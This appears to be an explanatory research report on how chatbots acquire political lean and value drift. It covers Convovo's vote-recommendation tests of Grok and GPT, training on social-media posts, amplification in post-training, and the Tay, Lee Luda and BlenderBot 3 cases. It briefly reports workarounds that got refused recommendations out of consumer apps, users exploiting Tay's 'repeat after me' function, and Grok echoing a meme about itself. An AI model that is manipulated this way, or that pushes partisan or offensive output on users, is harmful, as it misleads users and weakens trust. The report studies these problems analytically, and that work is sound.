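A much larger political gap appeared in October 2026, when Convovo, a research studio led by Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in 479 US races. Convovo used the developers' APIs with search on, asked about each race three times, and told the models to name one candidate and not to "hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding". The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？*, calculated the counts from Convovo's published data.

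| | Grok 4.7 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with search on | 1,437 | 1,437 |
| Chose a Republican | 952 | 29 |
| Chose a Democrat | 86 | 1,082 |
| Refused | 375 | 313 |
| Other answers | 24 | 13 |
| Races with three refusals, search off and candidates named | 441 of 479 | 43 of 479 |

When the models picked a Democrat or a Republican, Grok chose the Republican 92% of the time and GPT chose the Democrat 97% of the time. As shares of all answers, including refusals, the figures are 66% and 75%. Neither model simply followed local opinion. GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones, according to Bot Mutiny's *Study* (2026), which summarises TechCrunch's report on the research.

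X was one source among many for Grok. It appeared in the search results for 41% of the answers, compared with 39% for a conservative Christian voter guide and 23% for the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group. Nonpartisan sites such as Ballotpedia appeared too. Suppose X turned up equally often in the answers that picked a major-party candidate. Even if every one of those answers with X in its results chose the Republican, the other 59% would still need to choose Republicans about 86% of the time to produce the overall Republican share of 92%. Grok therefore leaned heavily Republican even when its search found nothing on X.

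The search results seemed to affect Grok's recommendations in some races. Parikh noticed that Grok was more likely to recommend the Democrat when the Republican faced a controversy, such as sexual harassment claims.

Convovo then turned search off and listed the candidates' names and parties. In 441 races, Grok refused all three times it was asked. In an earlier sample of 30 races without search, GPT still picked 24 Democrats and one Republican, while Grok picked three Democrats and refused 27 times. Parikh concluded that GPT's lean is "in the weights", while for Grok "it really is the search pattern".

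The conclusion about GPT is well supported, because GPT still leaned the same way without any retrieved text. The conclusion about Grok is less secure, because Convovo's second test removed the retrieved text R but also changed the question q, listing the candidates where the original had named only the race. Listing the names with search on would separate the two effects. Grok's refusal also doesn't show which candidate it would favour. It could have refused even if its weights favoured Republicans, provided its training also discouraged recommendations without sources.

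Grok's instructions are also uncertain. Every request to it carried about 1,240 extra tokens that the researchers had not written and could not see or remove. Parikh called them potentially "hidden instructions". If they affect which sources Grok looks for, part of what looks like an effect of search may come from the instructions.

The models also wrote different queries. Grok's searches focused on immigration, taxes, crime and energy, while GPT was more likely to look for positions on healthcare and abortion. GPT sometimes searched only for the Democrat. Parikh suspects that both models were looking for reasons to justify existing leans, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that search determines Grok's answers. If Parikh is right, turning off search removed Grok's justifications but not its lean.

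GPT leaned as strongly as Grok without relying on X. Its searches drew on Reddit, along with Wikipedia, the Associated Press and Axios, but the lean persisted when it answered without searching. X may still affect Grok, but a strong partisan lean in a model that reads X is not, by itself, evidence that the posts caused it.

The wording of the question probably matters too. Miyazaki and Thompson asked an open question in the same weeks and found that Grok relied on the New York Times more than any other news outlet, which the voter guides in Convovo's results would not suggest. GPT relied most on the Associated Press, Claude on Yahoo and Gemini on PBS, the US public broadcaster. About a quarter of GPT's citations were to government websites and almost a fifth to candidates' own sites, while more than half of Claude's were to news. Most pairs of models shared less than 10% of their sources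 when asked the same thing on the same day. A ranking of news outlets doesn't show how many X posts Grok read, but it suggests that the sources models use for a forced-choice question are a poor guide to what voters see when they ask something more ordinary.

OpenAI objected that Convovo's test did not reflect what people experience in ChatGPT, and the consumer apps for both models did refuse the question. Parikh later used simple workarounds to get recommendations from the apps, which largely matched the earlier results. Gentler tests of political even-handedness exist, but they don't measure what a model does when pressed to choose.

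### Lasting effects without new weights

Retrieval cannot cause value drift on its own, because retrieved posts don't affect answers given with search off. But most people who use Grok on X get answers with search on, and those answers can change while the weights stay fixed. Given the partisan reversal Törnberg estimated, a model with the same weights and queries would probably have retrieved quite different posts in 2020 and 2024. How far its answers moved would depend on how much p(a | q, s, R) varies with R. In Japan, adding X to the search moved party shares by less than 2 points on average. In July 2025, instructions to match the tone of a thread made Grok far more sensitive to what users had posted.

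A post usually stops influencing a model's answers when searches no longer find it, but those answers can also appear in later searches. Grok 4 has no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the internet, found the viral "MechaHitler" meme and gave undesirable answers based on it. An older model had produced that name on 8 July, and the new model picked it up through its context, without being trained on the posts. xAI then instructed Grok that outside sources on the web and X "cannot be trusted" about its identity or preferences (Willison, 2025). xAI had been deleting Grok's offensive posts since the day of the incident, but that did not remove what other people had written about them.

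## Training further on posts

Unlike retrieval, continual pretraining can give a model opinions that remain when the posts are no longer in its context. How much opinion the model picks up along with new facts depends on how next-token training works and on what the developer does to the model afterwards.

### What a model learns from a sentence

Suppose a model has to continue the words "Capping rents was". It computes a score zₖ, called a logit, for every possible next token k, and a standard formula converts the logits into probabilities pₖ. The loss on this one prediction changes with each logit at the rate

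∂L/∂zₖ = pₖ − yₖ,

where yₖ is 1 for the token that came next in the training text and 0 for every other token. Training moves each logit against this rate, so the token that appeared becomes more probable and the others less so. Over many posts with the same opening, the average of yₖ is the share of posts that continue with token k. The adjustments cancel out only when pₖ equals that share. If 69% of the posts continue with "right" and 31% with "wrong", the model's probabilities move toward 69% and 31%.

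Those shares are based on the number of posts rather than people, so a prolific minority can outweigh the majority. The model uses the same weights for all text, so an opinion it learns from posts about one city's rent caps may also affect sentences that appeared in no post, such as an answer about another city.

A chatbot's answer is a different kind of text from a post. A model could learn that people on X praise rent caps and still give balanced advice to a user who asks about them. Some evidence supports this kind of separation. In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) trained small models on mixtures of tweets, Reddit posts and Wikipedia paragraphs, then had the models write all three. They looked for links between the properties of each kind of training text and later losses of quality and diversity in what the models wrote. Of the 21 statistically significant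 links, only three were between different kinds of text. They didn't test opinions this way, but the result is a reason to doubt that everything a model learns from posts carries over directly to its answers.

### The "Brain Rot" experiment

The "Brain Rot" experiment by Xing and colleagues tested whether training on popular posts changes how a chatbot behaves. They built two training sets of about 1.2 million tokens each from about a million public tweets written between 2021 and 2023. One set contained posts of under 30 tokens, each with more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes in total. The control set contained posts of over 100 tokens with no engagement.

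The researchers took four post-trained models and continued next-token training on one of the two datasets or a mixture of both. They then repeated instruction tuning, the stage of post-training that uses example answers, with 5,000 examples from the public Alpaca dataset.

Two of the researchers' measurements relate to values. In the first, GPT-4o graded the model's responses to harmful requests on a scale from 1 to 5, and the researchers rescaled the grades so that 100 is the worst. A risk score of 88.8 therefore doesn't mean that the model complied with 88.8% of requests. The second used TRAIT, a multiple-choice personality test that presents concrete situations and measures how closely the model's choices fit traits such as psychopathy.

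Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights, changed the most. Its harmful-request risk was 61.4 before training on posts, 68.0 after the control posts and 88.8 after the popular ones. Its psychopathy score was 2.2 before, 39.7 after the control posts and 75.7 after the popular ones. The "before" model had also gone through the Alpaca tuning, so that step alone can't explain the differences.

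| Model | Risk: before | Risk: control posts | Risk: popular posts | Psychopathy: before | Psychopathy: control posts | Psychopathy: popular posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 61.4 | 68.0 | 88.8 | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.8 | 43.2 | 44.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 67.0 | 71.2 | 88.0 | 9.5 | 4.4 | 12.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 23.2 | 39.0 | 46.4 | 21.5 | 0.8 | 2.1 |

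Risk on harmful requests rose in all four models, but psychopathy rose sharply in only one of the four, Llama. Training on popular posts changed the psychopathy scores of the two Qwen2.5 models by less than 3 points, and Qwen3's score fell from 21.5 to 2.1.

The control posts, which nobody had liked or shared, also changed Llama, accounting for about half of its total rise in psychopathy and a quarter of its rise in risk. Further training of any kind probably causes some of this. When Xing and colleagues trained Llama on the same amount of ordinary web text instead, its risk reached 75.2, higher than after the control posts.

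The result for a random sample of tweets is probably the most relevant to a developer who trains on a live feed. Training on that sample raised Llama's risk score to 83.1, about four-fifths of the way from its starting score to its score after training on popular posts. Most of the increase therefore occurred without selecting for popularity and shortness.

Popularity had a fairly small effect on risk. When the researchers separated popularity from length, risk was 28.6 points higher with short posts than with long ones, but only 6.4 points higher with popular posts than with unpopular ones. Popularity mattered more for reasoning, where it lowered accuracy on school science questions by 16.6 points, compared with 10.0 for shortness. If "loud" posts are those that draw a lot of engagement, the experiment's evidence that they make a model unsafe is much weaker than the combined figures suggest.

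In another experiment, GPT-4o-mini sorted tweets by content, labelling them junk if they were sensational, misleading or superficial, and high quality if they were accurate and thoughtful. Llama's risk rose sharply after training on either set, to 84.4 with the junk and 83.8 with the high-quality posts. Junk left Llama with a higher psychopathy score (46.1 compared with 25.8) but also made it more agreeable and slightly less narcissistic. Qwen3's risk was higher after the high-quality posts than after the junk.

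Scores also rose unevenly as the share of popular posts in a mixture with control posts increased. Llama's risk was 68.6 with 20% popular posts, about the same as with none, and 89.0 with 50%, as high as with popular posts alone. Psychopathy was lower at 50% than with control posts only, then jumped to 74.1 at 80%. Because scores varied so much between neighbouring mixtures, any single personality score is weak evidence.

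### How far the results apply to larger models

Companies' main chatbots are far larger than the four models in the experiment. Xing and colleagues repeated part of it on Llama 3 70B, which has 70 billion weights, and training on popular posts lowered its accuracy on the harder science questions by about 5 points. The 8B model had lost 5.9 points on the same test. Greater size therefore did little to protect reasoning, but they did not test the larger model's personality or its responses to harmful requests.

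A developer can reduce side effects by lowering the learning rate, which controls how far each example moves the weights, but the model then learns less from the posts. A rate ten times smaller than the standard one removed most of the damage to Llama's reasoning. However, the loss fell from 4.57 to only 3.03, compared with 2.20 at a rate a hundred times higher.

The instruction tuning that followed training on the posts was also light by industry standards, with 5,000 general examples. The starting risk of 61.4 suggests that this tuning had itself weakened some of Llama's refusals. A company would normally follow continual pretraining with far more post-training, including examples of how to handle dangerous requests. A released chatbot may well change less after training on posts than the lightly tuned model in this experiment did.

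It is also unclear what the personality test, TRAIT, measures. It has the model choose what to do in specific situations, which is better than asking the model to describe itself. But a model has no life outside its answers in which it could be ruthless or kind, and a change in style may alter which option it picks. The popular posts were on average angrier and more negative in tone than the control posts, though the researchers treat this only as a possible cause. The tests show that posts can change a model's behaviour, but none of them covered contested political questions, so they leave open whether the model moves toward the opinions of the people who wrote the posts.

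### How a majority in the data grows in the model

An experiment on opinions needs training data in which the exact share of each view is known. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built such data from Pew surveys of Americans. They compared Democrats with Republicans, graduates with people who had not gone beyond high school, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. For each pair, they kept only questions on which the two groups' most common answers were on opposite sides of the scale, which left 200 questions for party, 156 for education and 104 for religion.

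They trained on half of the questions, in 25 rewordings each, and held the other half back. The share p of training examples that gave one group's answer ran from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, making eleven mixtures. They used three open models with 7 or 8 billion weights and three training methods:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains on example answers with the next-token loss.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes a chosen and a rejected answer to the same question and makes the chosen one more probable relative to the other.
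- Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has the model write several answers and reinforces those with above-average rewards.

Every model was first trained with SFT. Some had no further training, while others were then trained with DPO, GRPO, or both in either order, giving five training paths. The experiment post-trained models on survey answers rather than continually pretraining them on posts. SFT is still a reasonable stand-in for next-token training on opinionated text, because it uses the same loss and here covered the questions as well as the answers.

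If n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions on which the model gives group 1's and group 2's most common answer, the agreement score is

Agr(p) = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂).

A score of 0.5 means that the model sides equally with both groups. The amplification score measures how far the model goes beyond its training data:

Amp(p) = Agr(p) − p if p > 0.5, and p − Agr(p) if p < 0.5.

A model that gives the Democratic answer to 85% of the questions after training on 70% Democratic examples has an amplification score of 0.15, or 15 points. The averages in the table are calculated from the published scores and cover the three models, the three pairs of groups and the eight mixtures other than 0%, 50% and 100%. No model could average more than 25 points, because agreement can't exceed 100%. The last column comes from a separate test on party only.

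| Training path | Amplification on trained questions | Amplification on held-back questions | Starting leans that no final mixture could neutralise |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 15.4 | −5.0 | 0 of 33 |
| SFT, then DPO | 16.5 | −6.6 | at most 6 of 33 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 8.9 | −7.7 | at most 6 of 33 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | 4.4 | −10.3 | 17 of 33 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | 12.9 | −8.8 | 10 of 33 |

The majority nearly always grew on the questions that the training data covered. On the held-back questions, the models still moved toward the majority, but usually by less than its share of the data. On a social network, a loud group would therefore affect a model's answers most on the subjects the group constantly posts about, and less on everything else.

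Much of the growth arises because Liu and colleagues recorded only the model's most probable answer to each question. If 70% of the examples for each question give the Democratic answer, a model that learns this perfectly assigns that answer a probability of 70%. The Democratic answer would then be the most probable one for every question, and the agreement score would be 1.0 even though the model had reproduced the 70% share exactly.

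Users see a milder version of this effect. Chatbot software usually samples from the probabilities, and developers can lower a setting called temperature to favour likely tokens. A temperature of 0.5 turns a 60% to 40% split into 69% to 31%, and a 70% to 30% split into 84% to 16%.

Liu and colleagues argue that picking the top answer doesn't fully explain the amplification, because it persisted, at a lower level, when they compared the model's full probabilities with each group's answers. But this second measure can also show amplification when the model hasn't exaggerated anything in its data. If 55% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans choose an answer and the model gives it a probability of 70%, the model favors that answer more than Democrats do, and the measure scores it as agreeing fully with Democrats. The two groups did answer many of the questions in similar proportions.

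The amount of amplification also depends on the training method. DPO rewards any widening of the gap between the chosen and the rejected answer, so it tends to make a model more certain. GRPO compares eight answers by the same model, and when nearly all of them pick the same option, their rewards differ too little for the model to learn much. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is why GRPO amplifies least when it follows DPO, which has already made the answers uniform.

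Amplification largely disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning before answering. Agreement then rose roughly in line with p, so the models still learned the majority's preference. A plausible reason is that the model commits to one side early in its reasoning, and the details of the question determine which side. It would then split its answers between the groups instead of giving the majority's answer every time. Consistent with this, the models were almost certain of their final answers whatever the mixture.

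This isn't evidence that careful thought made the models fairer, because for SFT and DPO, GPT-5.4 wrote the reasoning to support an answer the researchers had already assigned. The "Brain Rot" experiment raises a further concern. After training on popular posts, Llama skipped its reasoning in most of the science questions it got wrong. A model that learns a majority view from posts and also learns to answer without reasoning might express that view more strongly. Neither group of researchers tested this combination.

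### How far retraining can undo a shift

Xing and colleagues tried to repair the Llama model they had trained on popular posts. They trained it further on up to 50,000 Alpaca examples, with 4.8 times as many tokens as the posts, and in other runs on up to 2.4 million tokens of ordinary web text. The Alpaca examples helped more than the web text, but harmful-request risk remained 17.4 points above its starting level, and accuracy on the science questions with written reasoning remained 17.3 points below where it started.

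Liu and colleagues had much more success with opinions, provided they used the right method. They started from eleven versions of each model, whose answers ranged from almost wholly Republican to almost wholly Democratic. A second round of SFT brought every version back to equal agreement with the two parties once the new data contained between 40% and 60% Democratic answers, so balanced or nearly balanced data was enough however strong the initial lean.

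DPO with balanced data left most of the initial lean in place. The researchers needed training pairs with a clear Democratic majority to neutralise a strongly Republican model, so a developer who supplied balanced pairs in good faith would still have had a partisan model. When training combined DPO and GRPO, some versions never agreed equally with both parties, whatever the data mixture.

The two sets of results are compatible because the repair data differed. Liu and colleagues retrained the model on rewordings of the questions on which it had acquired its lean, and they measured success on those questions. Xing and colleagues used general instructions and web pages, which seldom bear directly on what the posts had changed. A developer who knows which opinions have shifted can probably correct them, but repairing unknown damage with additional ordinary data is harder. Even a correction that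 works on the trained questions may not extend to others.

A model's earlier opinion may also return after training has reversed it. Liu and colleagues took Llama models that had switched from one party's answers to the other's in a second stage of training, and halved the weight changes from that stage. About half of the answers flipped back (59% for models that had gone from Republican to Democratic, and 48% for the opposite change). When both stages had favoured the same party, at most 1% flipped. So two models that give the same answers today can change very differently in the next update.

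Restoring weights saved before the model trained on the posts avoids this problem but also loses the new facts. Restoring them doesn't help if the drifted model has already produced training data for its successors. Companies often train one model on another's answers, which is called distillation. Liu and colleagues had politically or religiously slanted models answer 5,000 questions from each of three ordinary test collections, on common sense, general knowledge and school mathematics, then trained smaller models on the answers alone. In every combination they tried, the smaller model picked up some of the original model's slant, even from worked mathematics problems that mentioned no opinions or social groups.

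Deleting opinionated posts from a training set, or training a new model from scratch, does not fully remove the posts' influence if the data still contains answers from a model trained on them.

### Politics in the rest of the training data

Posts are only one part of a model's training data, and the rest has a political lean too. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) measured this lean in six open datasets, using language models to classify samples of documents. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in all six, by ratios ranging from 1.66 to 1 up to 6.29 to 1, with the highest in a set of example answers for instruction tuning. Politically engaged documents made up only about 5.4% of the pretraining data and 2.5% of the post-training data.

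Ceron and colleagues then compared the positions in each dataset with those of the models trained on it, on eight issues such as migration and the welfare state. The correlation averaged 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. They correctly note that this does not establish that the data produced the positions. Each correlation is based on only eight issues. The pretraining datasets are also so similar to one another (their average correlation is 0.96) that a model would probably match a dataset it was not trained on almost as well.

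These figures matter for a model that takes in X mainly because they describe the starting point. Törnberg estimated a modest Republican lead on X by 2024, so adding political posts from the platform to a left-leaning corpus might move a model closer to the political centre, at least for a while. This would still be drift if the developer hadn't intended it, but someone who measured only the model's distance from the centre would record an improvement.

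Later training can also hide or replace what a model learned from posts. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed models through post-training by repeatedly asking the models 550 questions on 11 topics and having GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Instruction tuning changed the models' stances quickly. Tuning a 3-billion-weight Llama 3 model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an OpenAI chatbot, raised the share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of the training.

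Tuning the same model on Alpaca raised the share of answers supporting immigration by 15 points instead. About 67% of the Alpaca examples that touched on the test topics took a supportive stance. This matters for the "Brain Rot" results because Xing and colleagues used Alpaca to restore normal behaviour after training on the posts, and Alpaca can itself shift a model's values.

Preference training after instruction tuning mostly had little effect on stances. In the standard datasets, the chosen and rejected answers differed far more in style than in opinion. When Bhatia and colleagues wrote pairs of answers that took opposite sides, DPO raised support for immigration by 53 points. Preference training could therefore have a much larger effect on values if it used users' ratings of opinionated answers.

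Bhatia and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning largely sets a model's values, while Ceron and colleagues found that the same political direction was already present in most of the models before post-training. These findings are compatible, because in the one model family that Ceron and colleagues could follow through every stage, the pretraining and post-training data leaned the same way. Neither study shows whether a lean acquired from posts survives a large, careful round of instruction tuning with a different lean. Knowing this would help considerably in judging how worrying monthly updates are.

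### Repeated rounds

Each round of training on posts shifts a model. When a model is updated regularly, the training data for each new version may also include text that earlier versions helped write. Grok, for example, answers users in public, so its replies become part of the feed.

Kovač and colleagues simulated such a loop for 20 rounds. They trained a model on human posts, had it write new ones, mixed these with fresh human posts, and trained the next model on a sample of everything gathered so far. With general tweets, almost nothing changed when models wrote one-sixteenth of the new material. Losses of quality and diversity grew when the share was an eighth or a quarter, and levelled off at about half.

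The experiment on political lean used tweets by US senators and varied the starting share of left-wing and right-wing tweets. Extreme leans in either direction became milder over successive rounds, as neutral tweets gradually replaced extreme ones. A moderate left-wing lean grew, and a moderate right-wing lean turned into a left-wing one. Such a loop therefore does not always drive a model toward the extremes.

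The simulation differs from a live platform in two ways that probably matter. First, each round began with a fresh base model of 1 to 2 billion weights, which reintroduced that model's own mild tendencies. A company that keeps training the same model doesn't reintroduce them this way. Second, the generated posts entered the pool without competing for attention, whereas users on X would like and share some of the model's posts more than others.

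A simple equation, offered purely as an illustration, shows what decides whether drift settles or compounds. Let xₜ be the model's lean on some question after round t, measured as the share of its answers that take one side minus 0.5. Then

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + a[(1 − s)h + s g xₜ − xₜ],

where

- h is the lean of the posts that people write,
- s is the share of posts in the training data that the model wrote,
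- g is how much stronger the model's lean is in those posts than in the model itself, and
- a is the fraction of the remaining gap that one round of training closes, between 0 and 1.

If g is 1, the model's own posts only slow things down, and its lean still ends up at h. A value above 1 could arise if people mostly share the model's more one-sided posts, or from a low temperature, since sampling at 0.5 roughly doubles a small lean. As long as s × g is below 1, the lean settles at

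x* = (1 − s)h / (1 − s g),

which is further out than h when g is above 1. If s × g is more than 1, there is no point at which it settles, and every round adds more than the one before.

If the model starts out neutral, human posts favour one side by 60% to 40%, a = 0.2 and g = 2, the share of the model's answers on that side changes as follows.

| Share of posts by the model (s) | s × g | After 12 rounds | After 24 rounds | In the end |
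|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 59% | 60% | 60% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 61% | 64% | 65% |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 62% | 81% | 100%, reached in round 32 |

After a year of monthly updates, the three cases are only 3 points apart. A test with 200 answers per version would be too small to distinguish them reliably, even though one of the models is on course to give the same answer every time. In practice, the growth would slow before that point, because g has to fall as the lean approaches its limit. If a temperature of 0.5 were the only source of the doubling, the last model would level off at roughly four answers in five.

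Training from scratch each time corresponds to a = 1, since none of the old weights remain. The condition for compounding and the level at which drift settles stay the same, but the model reaches that level faster. This comparison ignores the rest of the pretraining corpus, which would dilute the posts and limit the drift.

The results for extreme senators' tweets look like a case of g below 1, where the model's posts are milder than the data it learned from. Nobody has measured g on a real platform, and outsiders don't know s for Grok. An s of 0.6 seems unlikely across all subjects, but more plausible on a narrow topic where many people ask Grok the same thing and few write about it themselves.

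The level at which a loop settles also depends on h, so it can change when h does. Törnberg estimates that h for American party politics on Twitter changed sign between 2020 and 2024, and a model updated throughout those years would have followed the change with a delay.

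## Learning from users' replies and ratings

People who chat with a model write to the model itself, whereas people who post on social media write mostly to one another. The most enthusiastic chat users may not be the most vocal accounts on the platform. How much chat users influence the model's weights depends on how the developer uses their messages and reactions.

### From a conversation to a reward

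The simplest method is to train the model on users' messages as examples of what to say, using the ordinary next-token loss. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *BlenderBot 3*, point out that this suits conversations in which both sides have similar roles, such as small talk. An assistant trained this way would learn to ask its users for help.

The alternative is to have users judge the model's answers, and to train a reward model that predicts their thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. If the reward model fits the votes closely, its prediction for a given kind of answer approaches

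r = Σᵢ nᵢuᵢ / Σᵢ nᵢ,

where nᵢ is the number of votes that user i has cast on such answers and uᵢ is the fraction of those votes that were thumbs up. This has the same form as the formula for a feed, with votes in place of posts. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 users never vote, 80 vote once and 20 vote 20 times each. Those 20 people cast 400 of the 480 votes, or 83%, and the 900 have no influence on r at all.

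Most users rarely rate a model's replies. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) found that only 31% of users in the public trial of Meta's BlenderBot 3 rated anything, and that fewer than one in twenty of the bot's messages received a vote. Frequent users also supply more of the questions the developer trains the model on, so they have more influence over which subjects the training covers.

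The next step can enlarge a small majority among the voters. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers and the developer adjusts its weights to make highly rated answers more probable, usually with a penalty for moving far from the original model. If β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of this training is

p_new(y) ∝ p_old(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

for each possible answer y. Take two opposing answers that were equally likely at first, with predicted approval of 60% and 40%. If β is 0.1, the model will give the more popular answer 88% of the time. If β is 0.5, it will give it 60% of the time. The same votes can therefore produce a nearly one-sided model or a mildly tilted one, depending on a setting that users never see.

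Judging by Bhatia and colleagues' results on preference training, learning from users' replies and ratings doesn't change a model's political positions much unless people rate answers by the opinions in them. For example, a thumbs down given because an answer rambled trains the model to ramble less.

### Tay and the "repeat after me" function

Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot for Americans aged 18 to 24, on Twitter on 23 March 2016, and withdrew it about 16 hours later. By then it had posted more than 96,000 tweets. Some denied the Holocaust, and others insulted a well-known female game developer (Ingram, 2016). Much of what Tay posted involved no learning, although it is still a standard example of users corrupting a bot.

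According to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm*, Microsoft built Tay's language skills from anonymised public data and material by professional comedians. Fortune (2016) reported at the launch that Tay would get smarter as more people talked to it, and would record conversations to adapt its speech to each person. A bot can adapt to one person by saving notes and reading them later, which changes its context but not its weights.

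Tay also had a function that made it repeat whatever a user told it to. The reporter Alex Kantrowitz told WCLK (2016) that Microsoft had programmed this as a game, and that people turned to it after their questions failed to get bigoted answers from Tay. Sentences that Tay repeated on command are evidence of the user's views rather than Tay's.

A reconstruction by the blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) supports this order of events. Users of /pol/, a forum on the website 4chan, opened a thread about Tay at 11:00 and spent hours trolling it more or less at random but, in the blogger's judgement, did not poison the bot. At about 16:50 one user stumbled on "repeat after me", and five minutes later instructions appeared on the forum. If Tay had been learning quickly from everyone it talked to, nearly six hours of trolling should have had a visible effect. But this is one blogger's reading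 of public threads, and it can't rule out a slower effect.

Tay's repeat function doesn't explain every offensive tweet, and Walker (2016), in *The Internet Turns a Chatbot Into a Nazi*, called it only part of the problem. New America discusses one exchange in which a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened and Tay replied that "it was made up". This answer might have come from what users had told Tay during the day, from the original training data, or from a stored reply that happened to fit the question.

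Microsoft's statements do not settle whether Tay was trained on users' messages. On 24 March the company called Tay a machine learning project and said that "as it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate", which suggests that it was. A day later, Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability. That fits the repeat function better, though the company did not name the vulnerability. Microsoft had prepared filters, user studies and stress tests, but admitted to a "critical oversight for this specific attack". It had expected the AI to improve through more interaction, but did not explain how, or say whether any weights changed during the 16 hours Tay was online.

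The best-documented part of the episode is therefore that Tay repeated what users told it to, without a filter on what they could make it say. Establishing value drift would require showing that Tay's answers to the same neutral questions changed between the morning and the evening, including for users who weren't trying to corrupt it. Microsoft's account contains no such comparison.

### Lee Luda's stored messages

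The South Korean company Scatter Lab gave its chatbot Lee Luda the persona of a 20-year-old student. The bot attracted more than 750,000 users on Facebook Messenger in under a month. In early January 2021, people complained that it used racist, homophobic and ableist language. Luda's material came from old private conversations rather than a live stream of users, although the scandal resembled the one over Tay.

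Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea* describes what the South Korean privacy regulator found about how Scatter Lab built Luda. The company had used two of its other apps to collect messages from KakaoTalk, the country's main messaging app. It trained Luda's model on about 9.4 billion messages from some 600,000 people. Luda answered by selecting a message from a separate database of 100 million messages written by women in their twenties.

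An offensive reply from Luda could therefore be a sentence from a real woman's private messages. People who had sent more messages would have supplied more of the candidate replies. What users typed influenced which reply was selected, so a hostile user could draw out the worst replies in the database without teaching the bot anything.

With this design, the company also has to undo the damage in two places, the database and the model's weights. Removing a sentence from the database immediately stops the bot from using it, much as deleting a post ends its effect on retrieval. But whatever the model learned from the 9.4 billion messages stays in its weights until the company retrains it.

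The regulator did not report any shift in Luda's values between versions, so the case is not evidence of value drift. Scatter Lab let the bot repeat private conversations without adequate filtering. The case does show that a chatbot can produce offensive output without trolls or a loud faction in its training data.

The penalties concerned privacy. On 28 April 2021 the regulator fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won (about $92,900) after finding that people who logged into the other apps had not explicitly consented to this use of their messages. In June 2025 a Seoul court awarded the plaintiffs up to 400,000 won each. Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab* lists the judgment as under appeal.

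### BlenderBot 3 and its hostile users

Meta published far more about how its chatbot, BlenderBot 3, learned. The model had 175 billion weights and opened to adults in the United States on 5 August 2022. Users could give each message a thumbs up or a thumbs down and choose a reason for disliking it, such as "Rude / Inappropriate". The bot could also search the internet and store facts about the person it was talking to.

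Meta described the bot as learning continually, but Shuster and colleagues explain in a footnote that training would take place in "successive large batches" and that the model was "not updated online". A hostile conversation therefore could not change the weights used to answer other users the next day. Training in batches also gave Meta the time it needed to inspect the data before using it.

Xu and colleagues analysed 227,637 conversations from the first three and a half months. They classed a conversation as adversarial if a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages, a cut-off they call relatively arbitrary. Paid annotators then judged a sample of messages from both sides.

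| | Standard conversations | Adversarial conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Number of conversations | 167,509 | 60,128 |
| Average messages per conversation | 22.1 | 25.2 |
| Share of all users' messages | 71% | 29% |
| Users' messages judged good | 75.4% | 45.5% |
| Users' messages judged inappropriate | 4.8% | 23.0% |
| Bot's messages judged good | 85.5% | 77.2% |
| Bot's messages judged inappropriate | 0.6% | 2.4% |
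| Bot's messages that users rated | 5.0% | 3.1% |

Adversarial conversations made up 26% of the total but 29% of the text that users typed, because they ran longer. Users voted less often in these conversations, which contributed only about 20% of the votes, based on the published rates. Training a model to imitate users' messages would therefore give hostile users slightly more influence than their share of conversations, while training it on votes would give them less.

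Hostile users' votes were also more reliable than their conversation. In adversarial conversations, annotators judged 81% of the messages with a thumbs up to be good, compared with 77% of those with no vote, so much of the feedback there was apparently sincere. Votes were still a weak signal everywhere. Annotators judged 46% of the messages that users had marked as inappropriate to be good.

This weakness affected the reward models. One trained on 94,428 user votes predicted the annotators' verdicts with 80.7% accuracy, while one trained on 22,928 paid annotations reached 88.8%. Adding users' votes to the annotations, after removing users whose votes looked unreliable, raised accuracy to only 89.2%.

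Xu and colleagues then compared ways of using the data on a smaller version of the bot, with 3 billion weights. They scored each method by the share of the bot's answers that their best reward model approved. The bot started at 83.3%. Training it to imitate users' messages lowered the score to 79.0%. Training directly on users' votes raised the score to 85.1%, though the bot's answers then overlapped less with replies written by experts. The score rose most when a reward model labeled all of the bot's old messages, including those nobody had rated. It reached 89.5% when that reward model had learned only from users, and 90.4% when it had also learned from annotators and safety data.

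That score is partly circular, because in the last case the same reward model chose the training labels and graded the results. Xu and colleagues therefore used human judges to evaluate the full-size bot, which they trained in three rounds, discarding approved examples from users who had written anything unsafe in their conversations. The judges rated 85.3% of the original bot's responses as good, compared with 94.4% of the retrained bot's. Inappropriate responses fell from 1.3% to 0.4%.

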